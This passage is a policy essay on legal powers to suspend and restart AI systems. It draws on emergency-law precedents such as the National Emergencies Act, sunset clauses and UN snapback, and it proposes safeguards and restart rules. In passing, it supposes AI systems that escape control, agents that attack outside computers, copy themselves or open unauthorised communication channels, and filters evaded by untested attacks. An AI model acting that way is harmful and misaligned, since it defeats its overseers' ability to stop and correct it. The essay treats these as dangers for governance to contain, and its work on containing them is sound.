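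The government's legal tools also have gaps. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) find in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped control. If private companies did not act voluntarily, the government's realistic option would be to go to court. Cutting the grid connection might not work anyway, because on-site backup generators or batteries kept data centers running in two recent events. An official who has no lawful way to stop a real danger may well try an unlawful one, which a statute's safeguards would not cover.

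Many critics of emergency powers would keep them in some form. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* is about how to equip presidents for real emergencies without giving them the means to dismantle democracy. In the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos defend some emergency measures, but only in stable democracies where courts actively review the measures, other institutions act as checks, and the end dates are clear. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether these safeguards would work against a determined government.

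### What each safeguard costs in time

Most safeguards can operate after an order takes effect, so they need not delay it. Even an hour's delay can matter when AI agents are attacking other computers.

| Safeguard | Delay before the order takes effect | Misuse it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | None | Use for an unrelated aim | Excludes dangers nobody foresaw |
| Second signature | Hours | One official's grudge or mistake | Fails if both signers answer to the same leader |
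| Published reasons | None, if due within a day | Weak or shifting justifications | Officials can write persuasive pretexts |
| Legislative confirmation | None, if it follows the order | Orders with little political support | Party loyalty |
| Court review | None, if it follows the order | Orders the law does not allow | Slow, and deferential on secret evidence |
| Compensation | None | Careless orders | May discourage justified ones |
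| Compulsory inquiry | None | Hidden motives, repeated abuse | Arrives after the harm |

A narrow purpose is the simplest protection against a later official with different aims. Title 42 authorized action against contagious disease, but the pandemic met that condition so broadly that the government could use the law to pursue a migration policy. An AI statute should therefore also require each measure to reduce the certified danger. If the danger is a model's help with pathogens, the government could then suspend the model's biology functions but not ban its political answers.

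A second signature takes little time, but the second signer may refuse a justified order. With the illustrative figures from the earlier comparison of policies, a second signer who blocks four out of five wrongful activations reduces expected loss by 1.6 units, while a six-hour wait adds less than 0.02. But if the signer also blocks one justified order in ten, and the government then has to wait for a new law, expected loss rises by 2.3 units. On these figures, requiring a second signature is worthwhile only if the signer refuses fewer than about 7% of justified orders.

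One solution is to let the minister act alone for 48 hours and require a second signature to continue. The second signer should not depend on the same leader for a job, as the CDC's director did. In the United States, the signer probably can't be an official who answers to Congress. Nixon objected that the 1970 accounting board violated the separation of powers because the head of Congress's audit office would lead it, and in 1986 the Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. A judge is a better choice. American surveillance law already lets the Attorney General start an emergency wiretap against a suspected foreign agent, provided the government applies to a special court within seven days.

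Published reasons are a weaker safeguard than they sound, since the CDC published long ones. They help mainly by committing the government to one account, which a court or an inquiry can later compare with the evidence. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic no reasons in June, so there was no account to compare. Technical details that would help an attacker can go into an annex for the judge and the company's security-cleared lawyer.

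If emergency orders need legislative confirmation, they lapse when a divided legislature does nothing. Under current American law, a national emergency instead continues unless Congress ends it, and the President can veto the attempt. In 2019 both Houses voted to end an emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. Under a confirmation rule, a president would need majorities in both Houses to keep an order going. The Cato Institute proposes a limit of about 20 days for emergency declarations. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) also calls on Congress to act. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) lists short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer court review among the proposals.

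A confirmation requirement can also end a shutdown that is justified. Under ordinary Senate rules, 41 of 100 senators can block a vote, so a minority could end the shutdown without having to explain why. The statute should guarantee a vote by simple majority on a fixed day. In Canada, the problem was instead that a government with a dependable majority could expect to win the vote.

Court review has the worst record in these cases. Courts took two years to limit the expulsions, almost four to settle the Canadian dispute and nearly forty to clear Korematsu. But those cases mostly went through ordinary procedures, without a statutory deadline. A hearing within seven days, with the burden of proof on the government, would come while a 30-day order was still in force. Judges would also need their own technical adviser who could rerun the government's tests. Without one, they would have little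 choice but to accept the minister's account, as Jackson feared.

Compensation would make careless orders expensive, though taxpayers would pay rather than the official who issued the order. Canada's Act promises reasonable compensation to people harmed by its emergency measures. A 30-day suspension could interrupt up to $4.9 billion in revenue for a company that earns $60 billion a year, and a minister facing a bill of that size might hesitate even when the danger was real. Congress could compensate the company only if a court or inquiry finds that the order lacked adequate grounds. The government should probably cover the emergency costs of hospitals and other customers whether or not the order was justified, because they did nothing to cause the danger.

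A compulsory inquiry does not slow the use of a standby power, and in Canada it made the Prime Minister explain himself under oath. The Canadian timetable is too slow for AI, because a model could be obsolete before the report appeared. An inquiry into a shutdown should publish its first findings within about 60 days and examine the requests and threats that came before the order. A minister's refusal to act on the testers' certificate should also trigger an inquiry, so that decisions not to act are investigated too.

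## Ending the measure: expiry, sunset clauses and reversal

How long an emergency measure lasts depends mostly on who must act to continue it. A measure that continues until somebody ends it often outlives its purpose, because legislatures are busy and divided. If a measure has an expiry date, how long it lasts still depends heavily on how hard it is to renew. American law has one emergency power that a president can renew with a signature and another that only Congress can extend, and Donald Trump used both in 2026.

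### Renewal by signature

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, when the emergency Harry Truman declared in 1950 over the Korean War was still in force. Under the Act, an emergency ends after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, as Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains. Congress was also supposed to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, and could end one by simple majorities in both Houses, without the president's signature.

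In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such votes were unconstitutional. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to override a veto, which *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) calls "effectively insurmountable". Congress has mostly ignored the six-monthly reviews. That left the annual expiry, but The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* points out that the drafters did not expect each president to renew the existing emergencies every year.

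The oldest US national emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but on 3 November 2026 Trump extended the emergency into its 48th year. The notice gives its reasons in one sentence, which says that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements they made in 1981 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, 2026). In September he had renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026). Diamond notes that Trump gave no explanation when he renewed his own energy emergency in January.

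The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. About 47 were clearly still in force on that date, and the status of a few others is ambiguous. The Preamble counts 48 and The Fulcrum more than 50.

Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for economic sanctions, and ending one could release the frozen property of a Somali warlord, for example, so their long duration does not prove abuse. Sanctions on North Korea may well be sensible for decades, but a policy that lasts that long is not an emergency measure, and Congress has had plenty of time to write it into ordinary law.

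Emergencies occasionally lapse because nobody renews them. The emergency Barack Obama declared over swine flu in 2009 seems to have ended that way. An emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in early 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but the White House renewed it anyway. The COVID-19 emergency is the only one on the Brennan Center's list that Congress ended. Joe Biden signed that resolution in April 2023, a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

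An expiry date does little to shorten a measure that is almost always renewed. An emergency that a president has a 98% chance of renewing each year will last 50 years on average, compared with two years if the chance is 50%. A 30-day limit on an AI suspension would therefore have little effect if the statute let a minister extend it by signing another form.

### What happened after 150 days

Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 makes renewal much harder. It lets the president impose an import surcharge of up to 15% to deal with "fundamental international payments problems", but for no more than 150 days "unless such period is extended by Act of Congress" (U.S. Code's *Balance-of-payments authority* (2023)).

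On 20 February 2026, the day the Supreme Court ruled against his emergency tariffs, Trump became the first president to use section 122 for tariffs. He signed the proclamation *Imposing a Temporary Import Surcharge To Address Fundamental International Payments Problems* (Federal Register, 2026), and a 10% tariff on imports took effect on 24 February. Small businesses sued, and in May a trade court ruled two to one that the tariff was unlawful. The main dispute was whether a trade deficit is the kind of payments problem the law describes. On 11 June an appeals court let the government keep collecting the tariff during the litigation, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026).

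Congress could have extended the tariff but did not, and it expired on 24 July. Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, had thought an extension unlikely so close to the midterm elections, with voters unhappy about the cost of living.

New tariffs took effect as the old one ended. They were generally 10% or 12.5% and covered 60 trading partners that supply about 99.4% of American imports, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026). The government imposed them under section 301 of the same Act, which allows duties against unfair foreign trade practices. Its stated reason was that these partners had failed to ban imports made with forced labor, or to enforce such bans. It had opened the investigation on 12 March, 16 days after the temporary tariff began. Richard Neal, a senior House Democrat,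 called the justification "too convenient to be taken seriously", according to ABC News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026). Businesses sued again, and one group described the new duties as a third attempt to impose essentially the same tariffs.

The time limit ended the measure but not the policy, though it did mean the administration had to follow a procedure it had skipped in its emergency orders. It consulted more than 45 governments, received over 1,600 comments and heard more than 100 witnesses on its proposed remedies. Some countries tightened their rules on forced labor and got a lower rate. Importers also have a published record to challenge in court. However, a section 301 duty normally runs for four years before it can lapse, and S&P Global's *US trade policy is shifting from temporary tariffs to enduring leverage* (2026) notes that several other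 statutes let the administration add tariffs without new legislation.

An AI developer could have the same experience if an export-control letter arrived just as its 30-day suspension expired, which is one more reason to make the new procedure the only route. The statute should also cap total suspension time, for example at 60 days in any year unless the legislature approves more. Otherwise a minister could let one order lapse and sign an identical one the next morning, which Section 122 does not clearly rule out for tariffs.

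### When a sunset clause forces a review

A sunset clause puts the power itself up for renewal. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and within five years 36 American states had one. Under a typical law, a state agency closed on a fixed date unless the legislature reviewed it and voted to keep it.

In 1982 the advocacy group Common Cause, which had campaigned for state sunset laws, examined the results for about 1,500 agencies. The states had abolished roughly one in five, changed about a third, and left the rest largely unchanged. Many of the abolished bodies were minor boards. The states' reviews also took a lot of staff time, and by 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws.

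Texas kept its sunset system and gave it a permanent staff, which studies each agency and recommends changes before the legislature votes. Even there, politicians can use the deadline as leverage. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill to keep several agencies open, including the one that licenses doctors, because he wanted a special session on unrelated subjects. He got the session, and the agencies stayed open.

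How well a sunset clause works depends on what legislators know when they vote on renewal, as US surveillance law shows. The Patriot Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire in December 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two, including section 215, which let the government demand business records. Many members voted on these extensions without knowing that the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls.

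Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed the program in June 2013. When the next deadline came, on 1 June 2015, the powers lapsed for a day, and Congress then passed a law that ended the bulk collection. The sunset clause gave reformers leverage because supporters of surveillance needed a new law and had to accept changes to get one. But the earlier deadlines had passed without reform because the program was still secret.

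The same powers expired again in March 2020, and this time Congress did not renew them. A savings clause let investigators keep using them in cases that began before the deadline. An AI statute needs a similar clause for suspension orders, so that a dangerous model does not return to service just because the Act behind the order has expired. The clause should let an existing order run to its own expiry date but allow no extension.

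### When a sunset clause leaves a gap

Sometimes a power expires even though most legislators want to keep it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks with each other and the government. It had wide support in both parties, but it expired on 30 September 2025, just as a government shutdown began. Its renewal was attached to the funding bill that Congress had failed to pass, and Senator Rand Paul had blocked attempts to extend it separately. Congress revived it in mid-November, but only for eleven weeks.

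The Defense Production Act lapsed on 20 October 1990, while the United States was sending troops to the Persian Gulf, and Congress did not renew it until August 1991, after the war was over. The lapse did less damage than it might have because George H. W. Bush used older statutes to put military orders ahead of civilian ones. Such fallback laws are reassuring in a war, but governments also use them to get around limits.

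A short gap before renewal matters little if emergencies come at random. If a government needs its AI power once in five years, the chance of needing it during a given six-week gap is about 2%. The risk is higher if somebody can time their actions to the gap. A developer that expected an order to delay publication of its weights could publish them during the gap, and renewing the power afterwards would not help.

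The record suggests several rules for a sunset clause in an AI statute. An independent body should publish a review of every use, refusal and drill about nine months before the deadline, with a classified part that every legislator can read. The deadline should fall well away from the end of the budget year, so that a spending dispute does not decide whether the power is renewed. Legislators should vote on the power separately and be able to amend it. Readiness duties should have no sunset, because a company that dismantles its shutdown controls during a lapse may need months to rebuild them.

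Three or four years is probably about right for the first expiry date. A one-year sunset would come up before there was much to review, and legislators would soon get used to renewing it. After ten years, the definitions would be badly out of date.

### Sanctions that returned by default

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted United Nations sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear program. Western governments worried that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto new sanctions in the Security Council. The negotiators therefore reversed the usual rule, so that the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, a mechanism known as "snapback".

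Under Resolution 2231, any state taking part in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the UN Security Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief. Because a veto only stops a resolution from passing, Britain, France or the United States could use one to bring the sanctions back, but Russia could not use one to block their return.

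The United States tried to use the mechanism in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the Iran nuclear deal, gave notice under the snapback mechanism on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes for, nine against and two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same vote. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, three weeks before the mechanism was due to expire.

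Iran, Russia and China regard the restored UN sanctions as legally void. They argue that the European governments had broken their own promises of economic relief and had not properly followed the deal's dispute procedure. The Europeans answer that they started that procedure in 2020 and that Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, when the deal allowed 3.67%. The voting rule worked as intended, but it could not make Russia and China enforce the sanctions.

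| Measure | If nobody acts | Who can change that | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency | It ends after a year | The president, by notice | Dozens renewed, the oldest since 1979 |
| Section 122 tariff | It ends after 150 days | Congress, by passing a law | Expired; tariffs under another law replaced it |
| Section 215 surveillance | The power ends on a set date | Congress, by passing a law | Renewed, then reformed, then expired |
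| Relief from UN sanctions, after a complaint | The relief ends after 30 days | The Security Council, with no veto | Sanctions returned in 2025, but some states reject them |
| Order under the AI Kill Switch Act draft | It continues | The Secretary, or a court | Not enacted |

Snapback would suit a model that returns to service on trial. Suppose a developer is allowed to put its model back online on condition that it keeps a new filter running, and testers find after a week that the filter has failed. The suspension could return as soon as the testers certify the failure, unless a judge decides within 48 hours to keep the model online. The minister would not have to build a new case, and the developer would have less to gain from delay.

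To avoid a dispute like the Iranian one, the statute should also specify who may send the notice, what evidence must come with it, and whether the government loses the right to send one if it has broken its own side of the arrangement. The trial period should end on a fixed date, perhaps after 90 days, so that the company doesn't face the threat of a new suspension indefinitely.

### An order that ended faster than its effects

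Lifting a measure restores the previous rules at once, but people may already have changed their behavior. The Credit Control Act of 1969 gave the president a standby power to authorize the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, to regulate any kind of credit to control inflation. Jimmy Carter activated it on 14 March 1980, when prices were rising by more than 14% a year.

The Federal Reserve's rules for consumer loans looked mild. Lenders had to keep an interest-free deposit at the Fed equal to 15% of any increase in credit card debt and some other consumer loans. Home and car loans were exempt. But Carter had asked Americans to borrow less, and many took the controls as a sign that using credit was unpatriotic. Some cut up their credit cards and mailed the pieces to the White House. Consumer borrowing collapsed, and in the second quarter the economy shrank at an annual rate of about 8%.

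The Federal Reserve began to relax the controls in May and ended them in July. The recession had begun in January, and interest rates were already very high, so the controls explain only part of the fall. Still, they had a much larger effect than their text suggested. Borrowing then recovered. By December, interest rates were higher than in March, and inflation was still above 12%. Congress let the Act expire in 1982.

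The controls lasted less than four months and were easy to remove, but removing them could not restore the output and jobs lost in the spring. A suspension order for an AI model could also do more damage than its wording implies. If hospitals and banks conclude that the model is unsafe, or just that the government might suspend it again, many will sign long contracts with a competitor. Explaining publicly why the order ended would help a little. So would a narrow order, because customers can distinguish a faulty function from a dangerous product.

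### What can be undone in AI

A suspended service is among the easier things to restore, provided that the developer has kept the weights, the surrounding software, the safety filters and the versions that customers have adapted. Anthropic had all of these in June 2026, and Fable 5 returned within three weeks. A smaller company that rents its chips by the month might find that the cloud provider has rented them to another customer.

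Developers can also pause a training run. They regularly save checkpoints, which record the weights and the state of the algorithm that adjusts them. If an order requires a company to preserve both, the run can continue almost exactly where it stopped. A company that keeps only the weights can usually resume, but less smoothly.

A company that stops for 60 days while its rivals carry on may never make up the lost time. On METR's recent trend, the time horizon of the best models grows by almost half in that period. Some of the company's researchers will probably also leave for those rivals. People who want AI development to slow down will not see this as harm to society, but it still harms one company and gives the others an advantage they have not earned. This is another reason to base orders on a dangerous capability rather than on one company, though capability-based orders stop more useful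 work.

Stopping AI agents in the middle of a task can also leave work incomplete or unrecorded. An agent might have moved half of a company's customer records to a new database, or sent a payment without recording it. If the agent restarts from its last saved state, it may send the payment twice. Somebody has to check what the agent finished before letting it continue.

Nobody can recall released weights, a technique an inquiry has published or a trade secret an official has leaked. Deletion is also hard to reverse, so an order to delete weights should need a court's approval. The one possible exception is an unauthorized copy already running on someone else's computers, and then only after investigators have saved an offline copy.

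### A rule for restarting

Perez describes the staged return of Fable 5 as "a structured reopening that current AI-stop provisions almost entirely neglect". Aviation has a more developed model. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. It lifted the order in November 2020 and published what each aircraft needed before it could carry passengers again: new flight-control software, changes to the wiring, a sensor test, a test flight and new training for pilots. The agency had already sought public comment on its main technical requirements.

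Twenty months would be far too long for an AI model, which might be obsolete by then. But the method is sound, because an airline could read the list and know exactly what it had to do. A restart rule for AI should include the following:

1. Within 72 hours of the order, the minister states the fault, the test that will show the developer has repaired it, and who will run the test. The minister may add a condition later only if new evidence justifies it.
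2. Every condition must concern the certified danger, so officials could not bargain over access to future models, as they did in June.
3. The independent testers use attacks that the developer has not seen. Otherwise the developer may train its filter to block one known technique and leave close relatives of it working.
4. The model returns in stages, first to the testers, then to essential services and a limited number of other customers, and finally to everyone.
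5. Each stage has a deadline, and the rule says what happens if officials miss it.

The third condition requires a fair amount of testing. A filter that fails in 1% of attempts still has about a 5% chance of blocking 300 independent attempts in a row. So if a filter blocks all 300, we can be reasonably confident that its failure rate is below 1%. Having the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, all blocked. Automated testers can make that many in a day. These figures apply only to attacks like those tested, and a clever person may find another kind.

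The consequence of a missed deadline should depend on the danger. If testers have a week to examine a repaired chatbot and do not finish, the model could move to the next stage automatically, since the delay is not the developer's fault. If the suspended system is a group of agents that attacked outside computers, it should stay switched off if the deadline passes without a decision, and the developer should be able to go to a judge the same day.

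The burden of proof should also depend on timing. A developer that wants its model back online early, say on day 12 of a 30-day order, should have to show that the repair works. A government that wants to keep the model offline after day 30 should need a new certificate and a judge's approval. Otherwise, the model comes back online, even if the minister is still uneasy.

Restarting agents also requires the developer to replace every password and access key the agents held, search for copies they may have made of themselves, and remove any channel they used to communicate without permission. The developer should keep the old version and its logs in sealed storage until the inquiry has finished, because investigators cannot reproduce the failure with the repaired model.
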